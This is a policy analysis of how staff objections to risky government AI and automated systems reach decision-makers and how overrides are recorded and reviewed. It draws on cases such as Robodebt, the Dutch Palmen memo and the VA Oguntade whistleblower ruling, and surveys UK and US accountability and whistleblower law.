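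A direction takes little time and forces a politician to take responsibility for the decision. Some former civil servants say the possibility of a request is enough to make ministers consider other options. But no law obliges accounting officers to report their concerns. In 2016 the National Audit Office found several cases in which they had not asked for a direction despite serious doubts about value for money, including FiReControl, a failed reorganisation of the fire service's control rooms. Some officials feared that asking would look like a breakdown in relations with the minister.

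### Getting a safety objection to the accounting officer

Safety is not one of the four standards, so staff have to fit a safety objection into one of them, which is often possible. The Treasury tells accounting officers to consider whether a plan's risks are acceptable, and it lists high error rates among the threats to feasibility. The standards also apply in emergencies, according to HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026).

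The harder problem is that technical staff can't start the process, because only the accounting officer can ask for a direction. If a British department wanted the hypothetical asylum translation tool, the language specialist would have to convince a chain of managers that 11 reversed answers in 200 made the plan unfeasible. The managers might never write an assessment, since the Treasury requires one only for projects in the government's major projects portfolio, and a cheap tool can do a great deal of harm without being in it.

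The legal test is also easier to pass than an objector might expect. The Treasury asks for at least "a respectable argument" that the plan is lawful. So a privacy officer could be right that the government would probably lose in court and still not have grounds for a direction.

Even so, a direction makes a better record of an override than a US waiver, which a chief AI officer can sign without a politician's agreement. A department could adapt the direction process for AI by letting its most senior safety or testing official send an unresolved objection straight to the accounting officer, who would have to answer it or ask the minister for a direction.

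### Who approves risky AI in British defence

The UK Ministry of Defence has separate rules on AI, known as JSP 936. The current version appears to be 1.1, which the ministry published in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

Project teams rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by its likelihood and impact. Ethical risk here includes physical harm, unreliability and weak security. The rating determines who has to approve the use.

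| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A committee for the whole ministry, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of defence concerned, such as one of the armed services, which can delegate the decision |

Teams base the rating on the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended, which is a generous assumption. The team behind the driverless truck, for example, could keep the approval at a lower level by assuming that the radar brake works whenever the camera fails. A tester who finds that the brake sometimes fails with the camera has undermined the rating as well as the design, and should ask for a more senior official to decide.

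The rules also cover systems already in use. If severe harm is happening, serious harm is imminent or there is a catastrophic risk, the ministry must halt the system safely until it can manage the risk. This is stricter than the US nuclear regulator's procedure, under which an objection doesn't suspend the disputed decision. But the rules don't specify who can order the halt, and a junior operator may hesitate to do so.

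Each main UK defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that any trade-offs between ethical risk and military effectiveness are identified and managed. All of them have appointed one, the UK Defence Journal reported, citing the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Their executive boards must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

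Under JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's rules on AI, staff of any rank are supposed to feel safe discussing problems with an AI system. But the public version only refers to internal policy for reporting ethical concerns, so outsiders can't tell whether a tester's written objection reaches the official who approves the risk. The ministry also called the rules in many ways an "aiming point", because it was still developing the tools to carry them out.

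### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It did not use machine learning. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income or repay the overpayment calculated from the average.

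The calculation is wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income while on benefits for the rest of the year. The average over the full year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software treats that person as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

The Department of Human Services designed the scheme. Its first outline, in June 2014, did not identify the law as an obstacle, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, asked its own lawyers. They advised late that year that averaging income in this way "did not accord with legislation". A former director at the department told an inquiry that the advice was "black and white", the broadcaster SBS reported.

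The lawyers objected to the government's use of the averages, so better software could not have resolved their objection. The government could have asked Parliament to change the law, or used the averages only to decide whose payslips to check.

In February 2015 Human Services told the social services minister that the scheme would need a change in the law. On 25 March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the scheme within a budget package, as one of 51 proposals for social services. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. LSJ reports that no evidence shows the written advice reached Human Services at the time. However, the commission found that Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager who played a central part in wording the proposal, knew that Social Services considered averaging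 unlawful.

An outside check also failed. By the end of 2016 the press and public were complaining about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice and new advice from 2017. The commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. It also found that the department had falsely told the Ombudsman that the 2014 advice was about a different design, and had withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that it was about the same one.

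Anduril gave a similar answer to the Army's NGC2 memo when it called the findings outdated. That may well have been true. Robodebt shows why objectors should attach a description of the exact design they object to. If the Ombudsman had had the 2014 instructions, it could have compared the two designs in an afternoon. Instead, it concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme ran for more than two more years. The government stopped it only after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging were unlawful.

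The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). That is about A$2,000 each, and most of them had little money. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It also found that the legal teams inside both departments were "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). Government lawyers can evidently give a clear warning one year and help to explain it away a few years later if their managers want a different answer.

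The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four had not acted corruptly, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

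The main problem in Robodebt was therefore that officials did not pass advice on to the Cabinet. The government also went almost five years without seeking the Solicitor-General's opinion. The corruption findings matter because a clearer form might keep warnings from getting lost through muddle, but it would not stop people from hiding them. That requires a route to the decision-maker that the project's managers don't control.

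A rule requiring published overrides would not have helped by itself, because the Cabinet committee could not override an objection it had not seen. It could have helped if the 2014 advice had gone to the committee automatically. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that new policy proposals include the legal advice and state whether they need a change in the law, according to a summary in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024). The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process. If the committee had read the advice and gone ahead anyway, a published override would have let people use the government's own legal opinion to dispute their debts in 2015.

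### The Palmen memo

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the warning did reach managers. The Dutch tax authority, which pays benefits to help parents afford childcare, suspected fraud around a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In this case, known as CAF-11, it stopped the benefits of parents who used the agency and asked them for information. Many then could no longer use childcare. In March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that the authority had broken the law on suspending benefits.

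Within days, Sandra Palmen, a specialist responsible for making sure the benefits office followed the law, wrote a memo about the case, dated 13 March 2017. She reported that officials had left some parents' objections untouched for more than two years and had stopped payments on the wrong legal grounds, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. She called the authority's conduct reprehensible and advised managers to uphold a complaint about the case, compensate the parents and rethink how the office made its decisions.

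The management team of the benefits office discussed the memo the next day, at an away day. It set up a working group to look into compensation and talk to the parents' lawyer. The group met twice that month but did not discuss the memo as a separate item. The office's managers apparently did not pass the memo to the head of the tax authority because they wanted to wait for an investigation by the National Ombudsman. They did not follow the advice to compensate the parents, as the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer, heard in a later debate.

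After the scandal broke, the government hired the accounting firm PwC to find out what had happened to the memo, and PwC interviewed 38 current and former officials and ministers. A draft of PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo Palmen’* (2021) noted that nobody had archived the memo. It therefore never came up in discussions with the Donner Committee, which the government had asked to advise on compensation for the same parents.

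In March 2020 an official showed the memo to the government's internal auditors. They left it out of their report because it fell outside their criteria, and they later told PwC that it added nothing new on when senior officials had known of the problems. Leaving it out was defensible given the question they were examining, but it meant the public still did not learn that a specialist had recommended compensation three years earlier. Parliament received part of the memo on 20 October 2020 and the full text on 4 December, according to the covering letter *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021). By then the finance ministry described Palmen's analysis as very apt.

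The scandal is also known for a risk-scoring model that the tax authority used to pick out benefit applications for staff to check by hand. The model learned from earlier cases, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority in 2021. Palmen's memo was about what officials had done to the parents in one fraud investigation, not about the model.

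The two problems needed different remedies. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the parents in CAF-11 would still have needed compensation. When someone objects to how staff act on an AI system's output, the agency should be careful not to respond with a report on the system's accuracy.

The main failure in the Dutch case was that managers did not answer the advice. A published override would probably have helped more here than in Australia, because the managers had read the memo and only had to accept or reject it. If they had rejected it publicly, the parents' lawyer could have used the memo in the spring of 2017, more than three years before Parliament saw it. But instead of formally rejecting it, the managers set up a working group and waited, which let them avoid a refusal they would have had to defend.

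A publication rule therefore needs a deadline. Under the 15-business-day limit suggested earlier for reviewing AI disputes, managers would have had to answer Palmen by 3 April 2017. If they missed it, the agency should have treated their silence as an override and sent the memo to the head of the tax authority. Some advice would still need redacting, especially during a court case, but the Donner Committee would have known what to ask for if the agency had published even a notice that managers had declined to follow a specialist's legal advice.

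### Why inquiries make objectors look infallible

The lawyers in Australia and Palmen in the Netherlands were right, but their cases don't show that internal objections usually are. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, not after schemes that worked well despite a lawyer's warning, so mistaken warnings stay unpublished.

The earlier example of 1,000 systems shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose officials overrode all 195 of the reviewer's objections, of which 60 were right, and every defective system led to an inquiry. The inquiries would uncover 60 correct warnings and no false alarms. Someone who read only their reports would think every objection was right, when most were mistaken.

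The same reports would correctly show that staff had warned of 60% of the failures, which is a good reason to make sure warnings reach the people who decide. In practice, even this figure could be too high, because investigators who search thousands of documents after a disaster will often find someone who expressed a doubt. Inquiries are more reliable on how a warning got lost. The Australian anti-corruption investigators, for example, questioned more than 40 witnesses and could demand documents.

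Ministerial directions are better evidence of how often objections turn out to be right, because accounting officers write down their concerns before anyone knows the result. Most directions are given for "entirely legitimate reasons", according to the Institute for Government's *One direction*, so the list includes ordinary disagreements as well as scandals. A researcher could check how many of the predicted problems occurred across the 104 known directions.

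That count would still leave out plans that ministers dropped after a warning and objections that never reached an accounting officer, and it would mostly concern money. Agencies could get a comparable figure for AI from the log of reviewers' judgements suggested earlier, if the log also recorded each override and the harm the objector predicted.

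## Holding officials to account after an override

Australia and the Netherlands held special inquiries into ignored warnings years after the damage. The United States has permanent bodies that could examine an override sooner, but the watchdogs with the best access to an agency's files can only recommend changes. Courts can order changes, but few cases reach them.

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can change |
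|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's inspector general | Nearly all the agency's records | Documents from contractors, by subpoena | Nothing directly, but it can recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records, with less access to intelligence work | Records, by suing the agency | Nothing directly, but it reports to Congress |
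| Congressional committee | What agencies and witnesses provide | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Funding and the law, if Congress agrees |
| Individual member of Congress | What the agency chooses to send | Nothing | Nothing alone |
| Court | The agency's record of the decision | Obedience to its orders | It can cancel the decision or make the agency reconsider |

An inspector general is usually the best person to examine a classified override. If the Pentagon's inspector general looked into Grok, investigators could read the responsible-AI team's memos, find out who received them and interview the official who accepted the risk. They could not make the department switch Grok off. The defense secretary can also stop an investigation on national security grounds, but then has to tell Congress.

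GAO can compare many agencies, and it does most of its work because a law requires it or a committee's leaders request it. The senior member of the minority party on a committee can also make requests, so that party can start an audit even when it can't issue a subpoena. But an audit often takes a year, and nobody has to follow its recommendations, so GAO could document the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office but could not restore any of the posts.

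A committee can usually issue a subpoena only if its chair or a majority agrees. It can also question people in public. In November 2026, members of both parties on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee pressed Oracle executives about the rising cost of the veterans' health-records system. *A 'signal' to government contractors* (Will, 2026) reports that they also asked whether the company might use veterans' data to train AI, which Oracle denied. The denial is now on the record, and the committee can check it.

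Subpoenas are harder to enforce against officials. If an official refuses to comply, a congressional committee can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but that department belongs to the same administration. The committee can also sue, but the case may outlast the two-year Congress that began it. Congress's control of funding is more dependable because the agency will need money again next year. Congress used this power when it held back half of NGC2's money.

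### What a senator's letter can do

In July 2026 Warren (2026) sent Hegseth ten questions about the Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies, including how the Pentagon tests models against one another and checks AI-generated targeting information. Warren complained that earlier requests had produced no details of the contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use".

Hegseth had no legal duty to answer this letter or the earlier ones about Grok, and the reply date in such a letter is only a request. Congress as a body holds the power to investigate and delegates it to its committees, so a senator in the minority can't issue a subpoena or call an official hearing.

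A few members of Congress acting together may have more power. Under a 1928 law, agencies "shall" give information to any seven members of the House's main oversight committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue when an agency refused, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case. Nobody knows whether a court would enforce the law today.

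Letters can still be useful because they put questions on the public record, and a new chair can repeat those questions in a subpoena if the senator's party wins a majority. They work best when the senator asks for something specific, such as the date of a risk acceptance and the name of the official who signed it, because an agency can answer a question about its "safeguards" with generalities.

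### Why the public can seldom sue

If an immigration agency overrode its language specialist and started using the hypothetical asylum translation tool, a refugee charity would find the decision hard to challenge in court. M-25-21 gives instructions to agencies and leaves the White House to enforce them. Presidential and White House memoranda of this kind usually end by stating that they create no rights anyone can enforce.

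The charity could try suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), this law covers "final" agency actions that are arbitrary or unlawful, and requires agencies to adequately explain their decisions. But the signature accepting a risk is usually an internal step that doesn't decide anyone's asylum claim. The charity would also have to show that the tool had harmed it or its members, which is hard until someone knows whose answers the tool reversed.

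An applicant who is refused because of a mistranslation has a better case, because the refusal has legal effect. The applicant would challenge the refusal and use the specialist's objection to show that the agency knew about the fault. The objection is hard to get, because agencies usually leave internal advice out of the record they give the court. Anyone can sue for documents under the Freedom of Information Act without showing harm, but the agency may argue that the objection is exempt as advice.

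When a court does review a decision, it can check whether the evidence supports the agency's reasons. In *NTEU v. Horner*, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, an appeals court rejected a decision to take certain government jobs out of competitive hiring because the personnel office had not supported its claim that new examinations would cost too much. If someone had the right to sue, a court could similarly fault an agency that called a safety test "an unacceptable impediment" without any evidence. Even then, the court would normally send the decision back, and the agency could reach the same result with better reasons.

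### What counts as a protected disclosure

The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids agencies to punish most civilian federal employees for a protected disclosure. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of at least one of the following:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- a gross waste of funds
- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

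The employee doesn't have to be right to be protected. Telling a supervisor is protected, and so is telling a journalist, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. Testers and reviewers are protected even though raising problems is part of their work. Someone whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing may also have to prove that the agency acted in reprisal.

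If an official has lawfully used discretion, criticism of the decision is protected only if it also points to one of the five problems. M-25-21 gives officials discretion to accept AI risks, so a reviewer who objects after the agency has completed every safeguard will usually have to show a substantial and specific danger. A reviewer who reports that the agency skipped a safeguard without a waiver has a stronger claim, because skipping it may break a rule. The privacy officials whom Homeland Security reportedly removed had questioned whether an order was legal, which is also closer to the first of the five problems than to a policy dispute.

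Courts decide whether a danger is substantial and specific by considering how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making parks and a busy parkway less safe. The Interior Department fired her in 2004. An appeals court found in 2010 that she had disclosed a specific danger, and the department had to reinstate her in 2011.

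Vague complaints are less likely to succeed. In the case that led to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Yomi v. MSPB* (2025), an administrative judge rejected an employee's claim partly because the employee's statements did not clearly implicate a violation of any law. The judge also found no abuse of authority, because the employee had not shown how the supervisors' remarks had affected anyone's rights.

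### Two warnings about the same truck

Suppose the Army is testing driverless trucks, and a civilian tester writes to the programme manager: "The camera misses one crouching person in 500, and there is no backup brake. Soldiers start working around the trucks on Monday. I've attached the test logs."

On the earlier figures, each truck has a 33% chance of killing someone over its service life. The harm is deadly and fairly likely, and it could begin within days. The warning is therefore very probably protected, even if the service's acquisition chief has lawfully accepted the risk.

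Suppose the tester writes instead: "We shouldn't let machines drive near soldiers, and we chose the wrong vendor. This truck needs far more testing." The law probably doesn't protect this warning, because the first sentence is about policy and purchasing, and the second, which may well be correct, doesn't identify a particular harm. The tester could strengthen it by naming the missing test and the people the truck would endanger without it, or by citing a required test that the programme skipped.

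### The Veterans Affairs case

A warning about an AI tool can be protected even if the tool doesn't endanger anyone's life. In *Oguntade v. MSPB*, decided in September 2026, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many federal employment cases, revived a claim by a technology fellow at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The main facts come from Santiago (2026), *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*.

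Oguntade joined the department in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for decisions on disability benefits. The department expected its tool for classifying claims to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labour. In March 2021 Oguntade told a supervisor that the data did not support these estimates. A larger analysis of 716,000 claims then found that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

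The department repackaged the tool without changing the underlying classifier and put it back into use. Oguntade took the problem to the chief technology officer in May. In July the department withdrew the tool because it probably didn't reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the technology officer had recommended ending Oguntade's contract. The department removed Oguntade on 7 July with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

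The appeals board dismissed the reprisal claim without deciding whether it was true. The Federal Circuit disagreed because it found that Oguntade had made detailed allegations of gross mismanagement. Since there were more than 1.5 million claims a year, putting an unrepaired tool back into use was plausibly an error "not debatable among reasonable people".

The court did not find that the department had retaliated, and the department may still show that it had other reasons for the removal. A concurring opinion sensibly warned that the ruling shouldn't discourage experiments to reduce the backlog. Trying a tool that proved slower would not have been gross mismanagement, but relaunching the same classifier after an employee had produced evidence of the fault may have been.

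### Where an employee can go

The Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal office, handles reprisal complaints and disclosures. It can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, the appeals board for federal employees, to reverse a dismissal or discipline the manager responsible. If the office closes a case or hasn't acted after 120 days, the employee can take the claim directly to the board.

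If the office thinks a disclosure is probably right, it can require the agency head to investigate and report back. The employee can comment on the report before it goes to the president and Congress. Charles Borges sent this office his warning about the Social Security database.

This procedure's weakness is that the agency investigates itself, and the office can't order it to fix anything. But the agency must explain itself. In an August 2026 case about a federal employment programme for disabled people, the agency replied that many of the problems dated from periods of disruption, including the pandemic (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal disability employment program faced widespread compliance problems, whistleblower investigation finds*). Congress can then question the agency about that explanation.

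Other workers have separate routes.

| Who objects | Where they can report the danger | Who handles a reprisal complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian employees | A supervisor, an inspector general, the Special Counsel or Congress | The Special Counsel, then the appeals board, then a court |
| Intelligence agency staff | An inspector general, or the intelligence committees under set procedures | An inspector general, with no appeal to the board |
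| Military personnel | The chain of command, an inspector general or Congress | An inspector general |
| Contractors' employees | An inspector general, Congress, a contract official or a responsible company manager | The agency's inspector general and head, then a court |

Most civilian employees can give classified information to an inspector general or the Special Counsel without losing protection. An employee who gives it to a reporter is not protected and may be committing a crime.

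Intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern must involve a serious abuse, a violation of law or deception of Congress, and the law expressly excludes differences of opinion about policy. So a reviewer at the National Security Agency whose only objection is that a chatbot is too unreliable will struggle to use this route.

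A contractor's employee who raises a warning inside the company is protected from retaliation only if the warning goes to someone responsible for investigating or correcting misconduct. In *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, Oliverio (2026) reports that a former Oracle employee alleges being laid off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems in the new health-records system endangered veterans. Whether those supervisors were responsible for handling misconduct could matter as much as whether the warnings were correct.

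### How often reprisal claims succeed

Reprisal claims have no single success rate, because they can end in a settlement, a dismissal or a ruling at several stages. In the years before 2025, the Office of Special Counsel reported a few hundred favourable outcomes and roughly 2,000 to 4,000 complaints a year, which suggests a rate of around one in ten. This is only a rough guide, since the complaints also cover forbidden practices other than reprisal, and one complaint can produce more than one favourable outcome.

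Employees once did much worse at the Federal Circuit. Whistleblowers won only three of about 230 cases that the court decided on the merits between 1994 and 2012, according to the Government Accountability Project. Congress strengthened the law in 2012, partly because of this record, and employees can now take most whistleblower appeals to other federal appeals courts, so the old figure doesn't reliably predict how a case would go today.

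The formal burden of proof favours the employee. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The board considers the strength of the agency's reasons, its motive to retaliate and how it treated similar employees who had not made disclosures. In May 2026 the court held that the board may adopt its judge's analysis of these factors instead of repeating it, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Circuit*.

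The low success rate doesn't show that reprisal is rare. Some complaints fail because they are weak, but delay or a procedural ruling can also defeat a strong one. More than five years after losing the job, Oguntade has won only the right to have the claim heard.

Employees will consider their odds of winning a retaliation case before they speak. Suppose a dismissal costs someone $300,000, and they have a 10% chance of recovering all of it. The expected loss is still $270,000, before legal fees. Better wording in the statute won't reassure many people unless cases also become faster and easier to win.

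### Changes since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but refused to reinstate those who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. The Senate has since confirmed some replacements, including a successor to Phyllis Fong at the Agriculture Department in December 2025, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *119th Congress*. The new inspectors general have the same legal powers, but they know that a president dismissed their predecessors illegally and the dismissals stood.

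Trump also fired the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. The first nominee to replace him, Paul Ingrassia, withdrew amid Senate opposition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nominates Baldis to Replace Fired US Special Counsel* (2026). The Senate confirmed Charles Baldis in August 2026. Baldis had already spent more than a year in the office, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026), and had earlier worked for Senator Chuck Grassley, who sponsors the main AI whistleblower bill. That experience may help, but Trump fired Dellinger without any finding of misconduct.

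The appeals board has had similar trouble. Trump removed a Democratic member, Cathy Harris, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court let the removal stand while the case continued. For about six months that year, the board had too few members to rule on appeals from its own judges' decisions. By August 2026 it had two Republican members and one vacant seat, according to FEDmanager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*.

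On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. The ruling also casts doubt on the protection of appeals board members, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts left room for exceptions, because not every office Congress creates necessarily holds executive power. But an employee who accuses the administration of reprisal may now have to persuade a board whose members the president can dismiss without cause.

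Some dismissed officials have stopped relying on the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). Liz Oyer, the Justice Department's former pardon attorney, lost her job after refusing to recommend that the actor Mel Gibson regain the right to own a gun. Wagner (2026) reported in *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement* that Oyer called the board "a dead end" and sued for reinstatement.

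### The new category for policy staff

A rule that took effect in March 2026 created Schedule Policy/Career, a job category for career employees who influence policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statute forbidding reprisal against whistleblowers does not cover such jobs. Employees in the category also lose the right to appeal a dismissal to the board.

Schedule Policy/Career employees can't ask the Special Counsel to reverse a reprisal, according to OPM's *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Employees* (2026), the government's template for agency policies. Each agency must write and enforce its own ban on reprisal. If a manager punishes an objector for embarrassing the agency over an override, the same agency will judge the complaint.

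A privacy officer who comments on a draft AI directive might end up in this category, because the administration interprets it to include people who view, circulate or otherwise work with non-public policy proposals. A contractor's test engineer is unlikely to. The president decides which jobs to move, but had not issued an order doing so as of late March, and a union's lawsuit was on hold until then.

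Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel agency, said disagreement would be a problem only if employees tried "to actively thwart or undermine" the administration's priorities, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). Kupor is right that an agency can't function if staff refuse lawful orders. But somebody has to decide whether a reviewer who withheld a signature was obstructing the project or doing the job, and an independent body is more likely to decide fairly. POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* argues that without independent enforcement, whistleblower protections will be "merely symbolic".

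### The AI whistleblower bills

Grassley and five other U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Claimants could take their case to a jury if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days, and those who won would get their jobs back with double the lost pay.

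The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not help government employees. It defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce who pays for an individual's work, and it doesn't mention federal agencies. Courts normally presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include the government. The bill would cover an engineer at a company that sells AI to an agency, but not the agency's own tester. It mainly targets AI companies' use of nondisclosure and severance agreements, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley.

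Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups support the bill, but it does not appear to have advanced since the Senate referred it to committee on the day it was introduced. Another bill, which would expand the existing protection for contractors' employees, passed the Senate on 29 April 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*. It does not appear to have become law either.

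The AI bill covers dangers to national security as well as to public health and safety, but the existing law for federal employees doesn't include national security. An employee who warns that an AI system could leak military secrets therefore has to show that the leak would endanger people, or rely on another ground such as gross mismanagement. Congress would help agency staff more by adding "national security" to the existing law than by passing the AI bill as written.

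### Punishing, correcting or publishing

When a watchdog, a committee or a court concludes that an override was wrong, it can try to have the official punished, the decision changed or the reasons published.

Punishment is the remedy most likely to make officials too cautious. Suppose an AI system would bring benefits worth $50 million but has a 31% chance of a defect that would cost $100 million. If more testing isn't an option, the official should approve it, because the expected gain is $19 million. But an official who would be fired if the defect appeared, and would get nothing if the system worked, will refuse to approve it.

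Agencies should therefore punish officials for mishandling an objection, but not for a system's failure alone. Mishandling could include hiding the objection, misleading a reviewer or skipping a required test without a waiver. Australia's anti-corruption commission drew a similar line over Robodebt, finding corruption only by the two officials who had misled others. US law already requires agencies to propose at least a three-day suspension for a supervisor who retaliates against a whistleblower, and dismissal for a second offence.

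This approach could let a careless official avoid blame by keeping tidy paperwork. Agencies can reduce that danger by reviewing each official's record over many decisions. Suppose an official accepts the risk on 20 systems, estimating a 5% chance of serious failure for each, and six of them fail. If the estimates were right and the failures independent, six or more failures would happen only about once in 3,000 such records. The agency should then stop letting that person accept risks, which is a milder penalty than dismissal and more useful to the public.

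Correcting a faulty system does the most for the people it is harming, and an agency can start before anyone has settled who was to blame. Veterans Affairs withdrew its slow claims tool in July 2021, but the dispute over why it removed Oguntade continues. However, an agency that quietly fixes a system and punishes the person who found the fault will hear about fewer faults. Correction should also include reopening decisions that the system affected, because switching off a translation tool doesn't help an applicant the agency has already refused.

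Publishing the objection and the official's answer takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to prove misconduct. An official with a good reason for an override has less to fear from publication than one who ignored the warning. Publication also gives courts, committees and applicants evidence they often lack, though it can't force a government to change course.

Publishing the reasons for overrides could make officials too cautious if only approvals attract criticism. Agencies should therefore also publish their reasons for rejecting or delaying an AI system with large expected benefits, and estimate the losses the delay will cause. An official who keeps a useful tool from veterans, for example, would then have to defend that decision too.
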